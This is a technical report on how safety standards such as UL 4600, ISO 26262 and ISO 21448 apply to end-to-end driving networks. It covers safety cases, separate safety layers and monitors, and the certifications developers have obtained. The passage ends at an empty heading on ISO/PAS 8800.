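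## Does UL 4600 leave room for a driving function without parts?

UL 4600 does not tell developers how to divide up a driving system. It requires a safety case but lets the developer choose the argument. This seems to suit a monolithic model, because its requirements and test results mostly concern the whole network. However, the standard also lists many topics for the safety case to cover, and some of the headings match the modules of a conventional driving stack.

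### Claims, arguments and evidence

A UL 4600 safety case consists of claims that define what "safe" means, arguments that give reasons for believing the vehicle is safe, and evidence, which is the data behind those reasons (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020). A claim such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians" is too broad for any single test to support, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can attach a test or an analysis to each one. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, point out that these arguments are usually inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion more credible but do not guarantee it.

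The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes UL 4600's definitions of "safe" and "acceptable", both of which refer to the safety case. The developer therefore has to set a limit on the overall risk and argue that the vehicle stays below it. UL 4600 also highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole item (prompt element 6.1.1.3.a). Under ISO 26262, companies usually reduce the risk of each hazard separately. If ten hazards each cause one fatal crash in 100 million hours, each may look acceptable alone, but together they cause one in 10 million hours. The developer can add up these risks without dividing the driving function into parts, if it can estimate how often each hazard causes harm.

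Each clause of the standard is a requirement followed by a list of prompt elements. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* grades these elements as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Engineers usually read the grades as rules for when a team can leave an element out. A team can't omit a mandatory element. It can omit a required one only if the element is incompatible with the vehicle, and a highly recommended one if it records a good reason. Recommended elements are optional. Koopman (2021), in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, confirms that a safety case can leave out topics that do not apply to the vehicle.

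The safety case then needs two kinds of review. Experts from the development team carry out a detailed technical self-assessment. An independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The assessor can be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm.

### Topics named after modules

Section 8 of UL 4600 covers the driving functions, including planning, prediction and control. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, report that clauses 8.3 to 8.5 of the voting draft cover sensing, perception and machine learning. UL revised the requirements on sensors and object tracking for the second edition in March 2022, so details of the voting draft may differ from the current third edition.

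The table shows how a developer of a monolithic model could respond to each topic.

| Topic | Possible answer for a monolithic model | What the topic can refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Range, field of view and failures of the cameras and lidar | The sensors, as in a modular stack |
| Perception | How often the car brakes too late or without need | Nothing, as there is no object list |
| Machine learning | Training data, validation and version control | The whole network |
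| Prediction | Tests with pedestrians who stop, turn or start to run | Nothing, as there are no predicted paths |
| Planning | Tests of whether the trajectories are safe and lawful | The network's final output only |
| Control | Tests of whether the car follows the trajectory | The controller, unless the network commands the brakes directly |

The sensing and machine learning topics in UL 4600 cause no difficulty, and a team can answer the planning topic for the whole network. But the network has no identifiable element to which the perception and prediction topics apply.

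The lack of a component isn't always a good reason to leave a topic out of the safety case. If a car has no lidar, the developer can leave out lidar faults because they can't cause the car to hit anyone. A monolithic model has no pedestrian detector, but it can still fail to respond to a pedestrian, so the developer should restate the missed pedestrian as a failure of the whole car.

Restating the perception requirement in terms of the whole vehicle's behavior loses information. Hoss and colleagues describe clause 8.4.1 of the draft as requiring evidence that perception performs acceptably, including at least its rates of missed objects and false detections. Suppose a modular car meets 1,000 pedestrians and brakes too late for three, because the detector missed two of them and the planner misjudged the third. The detector also missed five others while the car was already stopping for red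 lights. Its miss rate is 7 in 1,000, but the car's late-braking rate is only 3 in 1,000. A developer of a monolithic model can report only the late-braking rate, which would not reveal failures like the five that occurred while the car was already stopping.

According to an NHTSA testing framework that Hoss and colleagues also cite, it is much easier to assess how a car detects and responds to events by testing its perception outputs than by testing its trajectories alone. Perception tests can show, for instance, how far away the system detects an obstacle and whether it classifies the obstacle correctly.

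A developer could try to recover this information by adding a detection head to the network and reporting its miss rate under clause 8.4.1. If the head is only a side branch, an assessor checking for completeness and traceability would find the required metric and might not notice that it is unconnected to the trajectory. A team that uses such a figure should include a deletion experiment.

Many other prompts describe the world around the car instead of its modules. Examples in Mobility Engineering Tech include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. A team with a modular stack could test whether its detector finds the tread, while a team with a monolithic model could drive the car toward one and measure how it responds. The prompt helps both teams because either might otherwise have overlooked the tread.

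### Checking claims after deployment

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a metric with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. Wagner and Carlan distinguish SPIs from evidence. Evidence supports a claim, and teams generally collect it before an assessment, while an SPI detects situations in which the claim might be false. If an SPI crosses its threshold in service, the developer may have to stop the fleet while engineers find the cause. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) credits UL 4600 with the idea of attaching SPIs to elements of an assurance case.

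Lagging SPIs measure harm or risk in operation, such as crashes, near hits and broken traffic rules. Leading SPIs, such as sensor malfunctions and perception failure rates, can give earlier warning and attach to claims deeper in the argument.

The difference matters when crashes are rare. The earlier test fleet of 100 cars has 10,000 pedestrian encounters a day. If the cars miss 1 pedestrian in 10 million encounters, the fleet will miss one about every 1,000 days. If an update makes the cars ten times worse, the next miss will still take about 100 days on average. But if 1 in 1,000 encounters normally includes a brief detection failure, the fleet will record about ten such failures a day, and a tenfold increase would be obvious on the first day.

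In Wagner and Carlan's framework, behavioural SPIs trace to functions such as perception, prediction, planning and control. Developers can tailor the SPI templates to their own architecture, but a monolithic model has no separate elements for these functions. Its team can still monitor sensor faults, processor errors and near hits, and can count late braking in simulation before releasing an update. If near hits normally occur in 1 of 10,000 encounters, or about once a day across the fleet, the team could recognise a doubling within a few weeks. Counting near hits would not reveal failures that happen without them.

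SPIs can also test assumptions that do not concern the network. Suppose the safety case assumes ten pedestrian encounters an hour, but the developer expands into a district where the cars have thirty. The risk per hour triples even if the network performs as before. The developer could count encounters by running a separate pedestrian detector on recorded video, and this detector would not need to be fast enough to work in the car.

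### A safety case without internal parts

In the earlier example, a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian appears 25 m ahead. The car must begin full braking within 0.93 s, and a monolithic model must command it within 0.60 s. The top claim could be that, within its operational design domain, the car fails to stop for fewer than 1 in 10 million of the pedestrians it must stop for. The table outlines an argument for this claim without referring to any part of the network.

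| | Claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full braking within 0.93 s is early enough | Brake tests on dry and wet roads | The road is more slippery than in the tests |
| 2 | The network meets its limit of 0.60 s in the test encounters | Track tests and closed-loop simulation | Simulated people look different from real ones |
| 3 | The test encounters represent those on the road | Exposure data, and scenes kept out of training | Some kinds of encounter are missing from the data |
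| 4 | The car stays within its operational design domain | Tests with sudden rain, fog and darkness | The car does not notice that conditions have changed |
| 5 | The computer runs the tested network correctly | ISO 26262 evidence for the hardware and inference software | A fault corrupts the weights |
| 6 | The car stays stopped until the pedestrian is clear | Tests with dummies beside, in front of and partly under the car | The person is outside the sensors' view |
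| 7 | The developer notices when a claim becomes false | SPIs and incident reports | The fleet has had too few encounters |

The first claim shows how much of the argument lies outside the network. The limit of 0.93 s assumes that the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 5 m/s², the braking distance becomes:

13.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 19.3 m

The car covers the remaining 5.7 m in 0.41 s. The camera, the brakes and the reserve take up 0.33 s, leaving the network 0.08 s, less than the 0.10 s between two camera images. More training would not solve this, but limiting the car to 42 km/h on wet roads would restore the original 0.93 s, and the team could justify the limit with brake tests alone.

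The sixth claim draws on a real accident described by Koopman and Widen. A robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging them underneath. A safety case that covered only braking would have missed this hazard. The claim applies to the whole car, so its wording is the same for any architecture. A team with a modular stack could also check whether the pedestrian remained in the object list.

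The weakest inference is from claims 2 and 3 to the top claim. A network may brake in time in every test encounter, but this supports a claim about real roads only if the test encounters resemble real ones in every respect that affects the network. For a monolithic model, the team usually doesn't know which respects matter. Suppose a modular planner receives only each pedestrian's position and speed. Coat colour can't affect this planner unless it changes what the detector reports, so one planning test can cover both a red coat and a black one. In a monolithic model, colour could affect any part of the calculation, so the team has less reason to assume that a test with one coat also covers the other.

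More testing strengthens this inference but can take tens of millions of encounters. The team could also test specific reasons to doubt it, for example by changing a pedestrian's clothing while keeping the rest of the scene the same. If the car's braking does not change, it is less likely to depend on clothing. There may still be other reasons to doubt the inference that nobody has thought of.

The same inference makes updates laborious. UL 4600 emphasises analysing how changes to the system affect the safety case, and Wagner and Carlan want software to do this automatically. If a team retrains a monolithic model, the software would have to flag nearly all the evidence for claims 2 and 6, and probably some for claim 4, though the brake tests would remain valid.

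### Dividing the development process

A safety case needs some kind of division, but not necessarily into elements of the car. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) divide the development process instead and apply their method to an end-to-end driving system. Most of them work at the University of Warwick, and one works for Wayve, a British company that develops such systems.

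The framework uses Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases by Bloomfield and Rushby. Its main addition is the defeater, an explicit reason why an argument might be wrong. Engineers have to answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. In the pedestrian example, one defeater would be that the network responds to the zebra crossing rather than the person.

Assurance 2.0 has five types of reasoning step:

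- Concretion makes an abstract claim specific, such as by turning "brakes in time" into "full braking within 0.93 s".
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one.
- Decomposition breaks a claim into simpler claims.
- Calculation supports a claim with numbers, as in the braking-distance example.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to test results or analysis.

Only decomposition divides a claim into several others, and it does not require the division to follow the architecture.

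Chen and colleagues split development into three phases: requirements engineering, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. They divide each phase according to its development lifecycle, then examine the results under six headings adapted from manufacturing quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. The phases and headings alone give 3 × 6 = 18 topics. In the verification and validation phase, for example, a team could treat the simulator as the machine, the recorded scenes as the material, and the definition of late braking as the measurement.

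This division works for a monolithic model because every network has requirements, tests and a period of use. A team using it could discover that the people who judged the trajectories had no clear definition of late braking, which no architecture diagram would show. But the framework's completeness concerns the process, not the traffic the car will meet, so a team could address all 18 topics without ever testing how the car responds to a person in a wheelchair. The process claims also depend on the same difficult inference, because a well-organised test programme does not by itself show that the network will brake in an untested scene.

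Two methods from the University of York divide the problem differently. SACE, which covers autonomous systems in complex environments, starts from the operating context. Engineers identify scenarios in which the system could cause harm and decide how it should behave in them before they consider its design. A team could do this for a monolithic model, with the pedestrian in low sun as one of the scenarios. The later stages pass the resulting safety requirements down through the design, but in a monolithic model the requirements can't be passed down any further than the network as a whole.

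York's other method, AMLAS, starts at that point, with safety requirements already allocated to a learned component. Engineers use it to build an argument about the component's data, training, verification and deployment. This works well for a traffic-sign detector. For a monolithic model, the allocated requirement is almost the whole driving task, and AMLAS gives the argument a structure without narrowing that requirement.

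Chen and colleagues also criticise AMLAS on practical grounds. They find that producing evidence on data quality and robustness takes a lot of work, that the method focuses more on development than on changes at runtime, and that engineers have to do most of it by hand. These problems affect modular systems too, but producing the evidence is likely to take more work when one component does all the driving.

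The York methods would work best together for a monolithic model, with SACE supplying the scenarios and AMLAS the argument about training and testing. The process framework could help the team look for mistakes in its own work. None of the three replaces a perception test that does not depend on the planner.

### The burden on the assessor

UL's *Intent and key principles* calls UL 4600 "technology neutral", meaning that it does not require any particular technology. The claim is correct in that sense, because a developer may build a monolithic model, and the sketched safety case shows that an argument for one is possible. Wagner and Carlan similarly describe their framework as independent of the implementation. Of its three main lines of argument, only the one about the vehicle's design and testing depends heavily on the architecture. The other two concern the organisation's safety culture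 and the response to hazards found in operation.

Critics can still object that a neutral standard leaves the hardest decision to the assessor, since UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria. An assessor who reviews a modular stack can ask for evidence such as detection rates, planner tests and verification of software units. For a monolithic model, no accepted standard specifies how many scenes are enough or which experiments would show that the network brakes for the right reason. Chen and colleagues similarly cite earlier work that finds it difficult to justify an end-to-end system by standards alone, because validated standards and guidance for this technology are lacking.

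Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech that developers have flexibility in what they build but not in how they describe its safety. The prompts prevent a developer from ignoring inconvenient topics, and SPIs can reveal a false claim after deployment. These points answer the charge that a safety case can contain anything its author likes, but not the objection about sufficiency, because a safety case can cover every topic and still have too little evidence for its main claim.

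Setting fixed thresholds now would have problems too. A rule requiring 10 million simulated encounters, for instance, would be easy to audit, but developers could meet it with 10 million similar scenes. A goal-based standard at least lets an assessor reject such evidence. Whether the assessor does so depends on their expertise and independence, and UL 4600 lets the developer choose an assessor from its own staff.

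Wagner and Carlan argue that a company can deploy responsibly before it has enough operating data to prove its risk target, if it combines testing, engineering rigour, a strong safety culture and feedback from the road. They warn developers not to lower their initial goals on the assumption that later updates will fix any problems. This warning is especially relevant to monolithic models, because their design provides less evidence and developers have to rely more on feedback from the road. Other people bear the risk while that evidence accumulates.

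Koopman's comments on end-to-end learning are cautious. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, he is quoted as saying that it gives companies struggling with modular systems "another bite at the apple". Learning directly from data instead of carefully labelled objects could let them work faster with fewer staff. He does not present these commercial advantages as evidence of safety. He has also argued that machine learning developers in general still need traceability that reviewers can follow through implementation and testing. Engineers who write software by hand can object when a requirement is ambiguous or likely to have bad results. If training replaces their work, that check disappears, and the tests show only how the result turned out.

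Siddartha Khastgir, one of Chen's co-authors, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop and deploy, but told the journalist Norihiko Shirouzu that he wouldn't call either technology safer. UL 4600 is consistent with both positions because it does not rank architectures. It allows the check that Koopman says is missing to take another form. For example, the assessor could choose some of the test scenes and keep them from the developers until the network is finished.

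Outsiders may never learn whether an assessor did this. According to Koopman, the assessment report states how far a developer conformed to the standard but omits the contents of the safety case, which the developer can keep confidential.

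## Can a separate safety layer carry the safety requirements?

A developer can avoid many questions about how a driving network works internally by not relying on it for safety. The network proposes a trajectory, and a simpler safety layer checks, limits or replaces the trajectory before it reaches the steering and brakes. The developer then allocates the safety requirement to the layer and leaves the network at QM or a low ASIL.

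Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, examines controllers that contain neural networks, like those NASA flew on modified aircraft. He concludes that any safety function has to sit between the controller and the actuators, and that it presumably needs input from the system's model of its surroundings. In a car, that model is one of the hardest things to get right.

### Splitting the braking requirement

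Under ASIL decomposition, the permitted combination D(D) plus QM(D) gives the whole ASIL D requirement to one element. In the example of the car travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 25 m ahead, the driving function must command full braking within 0.60 s of the first image that shows the pedestrian. The team could write two requirements:

- QM(D): the driving network plans a trajectory that stops before the pedestrian.
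- D(D): the safety layer commands full braking within 0.60 s if the car would otherwise hit something in its path.

The layer has to meet the time limit even if the network contributes nothing. Suppose the network takes 0.35 s to plan a trajectory, and the layer's camera-based perception, like that of the earlier modular stack, also takes 0.35 s after the first image arrives. If the layer waits for the trajectory before examining the road, it finishes after 0.70 s, which is too late. If it examines the road while the network is planning, it has 0.25 s left to compare the trajectory with the obstacle and command the brakes.

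Timing is only part of what the layer needs to get right.

| Condition | In the pedestrian example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The layer can meet the requirement alone | It detects the pedestrian and commands the brakes | It depends on what the network detected |
| The two elements are sufficiently independent | Low sun does not defeat both | They share a camera, training data or a pretrained network |
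| The network cannot block the layer | The brakes obey the layer if the two disagree | The layer is switched off |
| The layer has a safe action | The car stops in its lane | Stopping creates a new hazard |
| The layer rarely intervenes without need | The car keeps driving on an empty road | A false detection triggers the brakes |

Ladkin recounts a case in which a safety layer was switched off. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with automatic braking, but that system was off because the car relied on Uber's own. The sensors detected the woman, but Uber's software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds and braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

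### A rule for trajectories

The simplest kind of layer applies a fixed rule to each trajectory. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such rules. According to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), Mobileye wanted RSS to become an industry standard that would define safety for an automated car and help assign fault after a collision.

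One of the rules sets a minimum distance to whatever is ahead. For a stationary obstacle, its usual form reduces to:

minimum distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

Here v is the car's speed, ρ is its response time, a is the most it might accelerate while responding, and b is the braking it can be sure of. With a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s², the result is:

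13.9 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 14.9² / 16 ≈ 21.1 m

The car reaches this distance 0.28 s after the pedestrian appears. If it is braking fully 0.5 s later, the total is 0.78 s, within the limit of 0.93 s.

Engineers can specify this rule exactly and test the code against it, whatever network produced the trajectory, but the rule's input is difficult. If perception places the pedestrian 3 m too far away, full braking starts after about 1.0 s, which is too late. If perception reports no obstacle, any trajectory satisfies the rule. Mobileye itself measures perception failures separately from driving-policy failures, and a rule about distances addresses only driving policy.

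However, the layer only has to detect obstacles, not recognise pedestrians, and Salay and Czarnecki considered obstacle detection possible with ordinary programming. The layer could use lidar or radar with conventional signal processing to brake for anything solid in the car's path, including an overturned lorry. This is the most promising version of the remedy because the layer itself avoids the original difficulty with learned perception.

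Such a layer can respond only to something that is already in the path. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead. At 50 km/h the car needs 12.1 m for braking alone, so no layer can prevent the collision. The camera, perception, brakes and reserve take up 0.68 s in total, so the car can stop within 10 m only if it is already down to about 30 km/h (8.3 m/s):

8.3 × 0.68 + 8.3² / 16 ≈ 10 m

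The driving network, which has no ASIL, still has to slow the car beside the van before anyone appears. The team could add a rule to the layer that limits the car's speed beside parked vehicles, but the layer would then have to recognise parked vehicles. Each such rule makes the layer more like a second driving system.

### Monitoring a detector

A monitor can also check a learned detector's output for warning signs. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a framework called FAME that generates such monitors from formal requirements. In their test, anything the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead had to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

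They ran YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, in 200 simulated scenarios. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios. The detector failed in 31 of the 100 difficult ones, which had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one case, the car turned into low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had vanished from the detector's output without leaving the area.

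The monitor could do this only because the detector had found the pedestrian before the glare began. If a pedestrian first comes into view during the glare, the detector may never classify them, in which case the requirement never applies.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector classified the pedestrian with high confidence as a different object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose another rule that forbids the detector from labeling a pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of what every object is, but a car on the road has no such record.

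The 93.5% figure is based on only 31 failures, so the true rate could be as low as 79% at 95% confidence. Yang and Wang also counted failures using the same requirement that the monitor enforces, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous scenes the requirement leaves out. Even if the figure is accurate, it is too low for the pedestrian target. If a network misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians and the monitor catches 29 of every 31 misses, the car still misses about 1 in 155,000, compared with a target of 1 in 10 million.

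Yang and Wang suggest pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor developed to a lower level, such as ASIL B. That combination is not permitted if the AI component is rated QM, because the monitor would then have to meet D(D). It would also be hard to argue that a monitor is independent of a detector whose output it takes as input.

The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time, largely because it did no perception of its own. It relied on the detector's labels and confidence scores, so a team could not attach it to a monolithic model, which outputs neither. Yang and Wang describe what a car could do after an alarm, such as stopping or switching to a backup controller, but they don't report testing these responses.

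### Braking for nothing

Yang and Wang point out that a needless intervention, such as sudden braking on a clear highway, is a hazard in itself. They calculate that a system with no false alarms in 100 scenarios could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If each scenario counts as one pedestrian encounter and the car has ten encounters an hour, that rate would mean a false alarm about every three hours.

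Suppose a driverless car on a motorway brakes at 8 m/s² from 108 km/h (30 m/s) for no reason, with another car 30 m behind. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and brakes just as hard, the second car still hits the first at a relative speed of 12 m/s (43 km/h).

The team therefore needs another safety goal, against unintended hard braking, and the earlier decomposition does not work for it. Either element can brake on its own to prevent a missed stop, so either, including the QM-rated network, can also cause a needless one. To prevent the network from doing so, the safety layer would have to cancel the network's braking whenever the layer detected no obstacle. If the network had correctly braked for a pedestrian that the layer missed, cancelling the braking could kill the pedestrian.

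The team could instead limit the network to gentle braking, much as the roadworks vehicle's engineers limited its steering angle. With a limit of 3 m/s², the following car in the motorway example stays about 25 m behind. But braking that gently from 50 km/h takes 32 m, so the network could not stop for a pedestrian 25 m ahead, and the safety layer would have to carry out every emergency stop.

Stopping can be the wrong response even if the danger is real. A car that stops in a motorway lane at night to avoid one collision may cause another. To move the car to the hard shoulder instead, the safety layer has to find the lane markings, predict the traffic and plan a path.

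### A complete second stack

NVIDIA's design goes furthest in this direction. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes driver-assistance software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA that pairs an end-to-end driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack" to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

In a diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025), the end-to-end model proposes a plan, and safety guardrails check it for anomalies and uncertainty. The controller then receives either the validated plan or a fallback plan from a modular stack. According to Constellation Research, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, included a "policy and safety evaluator" when he described the stack in January 2026.

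According to Turing Post, Halos is the name of NVIDIA's whole safety programme, but Kani also used it in an interview to mean only the classical guardrails. In 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, supported by perception of the surroundings and automatic emergency braking.

For a driverless car, this design is the closest match to D(D) plus QM(D), because the second stack can plan a path as well as brake. It also has separate perception and planning elements that engineers can allocate requirements to.

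A classical stack can still contain learned software. NVIDIA's safety report describes driving software that runs more than 20 neural networks at once, alongside conventional computer vision. If the parallel stack uses the same perception, it can also miss a pedestrian without any fault, although engineers would at least have an object list to test.

The element that chooses between the two plans also needs ASIL D, because a perfect fallback plan doesn't help if this element accepts a dangerous plan from the network. Neither Kani's account nor the product brief reports how often the guardrails reject a plan, how often they reject a good one, or how often both stacks miss the same object. The company's ASIL D claim for the 2026 system covers the core of the operating system, not the guardrails.

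### Learned models that check other learned models

Some designs use AI for the check as well. Kirchner and colleagues go further with a transformer concept that builds the redundancy into a single network. If one sensor degrades, they expect the others to keep supplying useful features. They compare the step that merges the features to voting between redundant hardware channels. But engineers can specify and test a hardware voter's rule, whereas training determines how this network weighs its sensors. All the network's outputs depend on the merged features, so a mistake in the merging can affect them all.

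The concept also feeds the driver's requests, including those for entertainment, into the same final network as the images. Under ISO 26262, the team would have to show that asking for music can't change how the car responds to a pedestrian. Kirchner and colleagues report no experiments. They leave monitoring the merged features and validating behaviour under real failures to future work.

Mobileye keeps its sensor channels separate for longer. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel each build a full model of the surroundings. Driving decisions are harder to combine, because three systems could propose turning left, turning right and going straight, which leaves no majority. Mobileye therefore gives its three systems different roles: the primary proposes a trajectory, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the fallback provides the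 trajectory the car uses if the guardian rejects the primary's.

Slides from Mobileye state that if each system fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability on the order of ε². This follows because at least two systems have to fail together:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
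- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it anyway, and the fallback is wrong.

Each case has a probability of at most ε², so the total is at most 3ε². If each system fails once in 1,000 decisions, the combination fails about three times in a million. As with redundant detectors, this figure would rise considerably if the systems shared even a small fraction of their failures, so the team still has to show that they fail independently.

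Two models with separate jobs may not be independent if they were developed from the same model. NVIDIA offers its Alpamayo 1 model as a starting point for evaluators, automatic labelling tools and smaller driving models. If a team used it for both the driving model and the evaluator, both could inherit the same weakness, such as poor recognition of people in wheelchairs.

Waymo, which operates robotaxis, rejects pure end-to-end driving because the model's decisions are hard to understand. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer is itself AI-based, using techniques such as reinforcement learning.

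Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) against relying on a single end-to-end system because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". The same concern applies to a safety layer that uses AI. Engineers can program a limit on acceleration and test it as ordinary software, but the safety layer must interpret the scene to decide whether a trajectory risks a collision.

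An earlier post, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes an underlying model in which two encoders process the sensor data and feed a single decoder. The decoder generates both the trajectories and the signals for validating them. If the encoders miss a pedestrian, the validation signals may miss the pedestrian too, so the validation may not be independent of the driving model. The validation layer may have other inputs, but the post doesn't specify any. The model also produces readable objects and road features that Waymo uses for safety checks.

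Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This result reflects the whole car, including the safety layer. To show how much the layer contributes, Waymo would have to publish how often the layer intervenes, or compare simulated driving with and without it.

Wayve has published much less. Its 2026 funding announcement, on the website of its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, mentions a "safety-by-design architecture" without describing it. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* reports that Wayve and the chipmaker Qualcomm combine a chip, active safety systems and Wayve's driving model in one package. The safety systems might serve as a separate safety layer, but the article doesn't say whether they can override the driving model.

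| Developer | Stated design | Evidence for the safety layer in these descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | End-to-end model, guardrails and a parallel classical stack | No rejection rates or tests of joint failures |
| Mobileye | Separate sensor channels, with a primary, guardian and fallback | A theorem that assumes independent failures |
| Waymo | AI-based layer that checks every trajectory | Crash rates for the whole car only |
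| Wayve | A "safety-by-design architecture" | None |

### Which system does the assessor examine?

The three forms of safety layer suit different parts of the problem.

| Form | Where it works best | What the team still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based limit | Physical limits and obstacles already in the path | Perception gives the rule correct distances |
| Parallel modular stack | Reaching a safe place after the driving model fails | Its own perception and the choice between plans are reliable |
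| Redundant learned models | Scenes that engineers cannot describe in rules | The models do not fail together |

Under ISO 26262, D(D) plus QM(D) allows a monolithic model. The assessor focuses on the safety layer, and the team has to show that the network can't interfere with it, but the ASIL D software requirements do not apply to the network's internal structure. If the layer is a complete modular stack, the team has to build and justify a second driving system in addition to the network.

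Under ISO 21448, the team can't set the network aside as easily, because rating it QM doesn't change how often the car misses pedestrians. In the earlier two-channel example, the miss rates were 1 in 10,000 for the network and 1 in 1,000 for the layer, so the team relies on the network's low rate to meet the car's target. The team's safety case under UL 4600 needs evidence for that rate and for the independence of the misses. If it doesn't rely on the network, the layer alone has to reach 1 in 10 million.

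Retraining the network can also make the car less safe when the layer stays the same. Suppose the original network mostly missed pedestrians in low sun, where a lidar-based layer works well. A new version copes with the sun and misses only 1 in 20,000 pedestrians, mostly in heavy spray from other vehicles. If spray also affects the lidar, so that the layer misses 1 in 20 of these people, the car misses:

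1/20,000 × 1/20 = 1 in 400,000

The new network misses half as many pedestrians as the old one, but the network and safety layer together miss 25 times as many as before. The team therefore has to test the two together after every update.

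## What have developers of end-to-end systems had assessed against these standards?

Developers often announce that an outside body has certified or assessed their safety work. The assessment can cover the company's procedures, a chip, software or the behaviour of a whole car, so its value as evidence about a driving network depends on what the assessor examined.

A search of public statements found no certificate under any of the four standards for a monolithic driving model. The search covered NVIDIA, Wayve, Momenta, Horizon Robotics, XPeng, Mobileye and Waymo, and ISO/PAS 8800 certificates in general. It did not cover Tesla, assessments under UL 4600 or the assessors' own certificate registers, so such a certificate may exist.

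### What each kind of statement supports

A process certificate confirms that an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them. For example, the assessor TÜV Rheinland audited the Chinese chip maker SG Micro and issued *Certificate No. 968/A-FSM 286.01/25*, which covers ISO 26262 Parts 2, 5 and 9, with extracts from Part 8. It does not cover Part 6, on software, so a customer could not use it to support a claim about software. For a driving network, a process certificate could show that the developer has a procedure for collecting images of pedestrians in low sun, but not that the dataset contains enough of these images or that the car brakes for such pedestrians.

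A product certificate applies to a particular piece of hardware or software. Baidu Apollo (2025), the automated-driving business of the Chinese company Baidu, announced an ASIL D certificate from SGS for a software framework called VOS SYS. Momenta (2024, 2026), a Chinese supplier of driving software, announced ASIL D product certificates from TÜV Rheinland for four middleware modules. A customer can use such a certificate as evidence about the named product, but not about other software on the same computer.

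A company can have both its processes and its products assessed. NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* (2023) reports an ASIL D certificate for the company's hardware development processes and separate assessments of two generations of its chips.

The TÜV SÜD audits reported for Waymo and Mobileye do not show conformity with any of the four standards. Independent assessors such as TÜV SÜD compare a system, a plan or a set of documents with stated criteria, and may or may not issue a certificate. Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme against an industry best practice and ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. Mobileye received a formal recommendation from TÜV SÜD in March 2026 for its Level 4 safety management system, after a year-long review of processes, policies and responsibilities, according to MarkLines' *Mobileye's safety management system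 for SAE Level 4 certified by TUV SUD*. S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* identifies the criteria as those of an EU regulation.

A self-declaration is a developer's own claim of compliance. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier of chips and driver-assistance software, claimed in 2025 that all its solutions fully comply with international and EU safety regulations and certification requirements. In S&P Global's *Momenta's insights on ADAS and robo-taxi development*, Momenta states that its Level 4 system has redundant hardware and software to meet all regulatory and safety requirements. Neither company names a standard in its claim, so outsiders have little to check.

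The wording of a claim can also show how far the work has progressed. NVIDIA lists its DriveOS 6.0 operating system as conforming with ASIL D. AEE Mobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* describes the operating system in the newer Halos OS as "designed to meet" ASIL D requirements, and that wording on its own indicates only a development target. In slides about Waymo's safety work, Victor (2021) lists participation in revisions of ISO 26262 and engagement in ISO/PAS 8800. Helping to write standards shows expertise, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars meet them.

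### Certificates under ISO/PAS 8800

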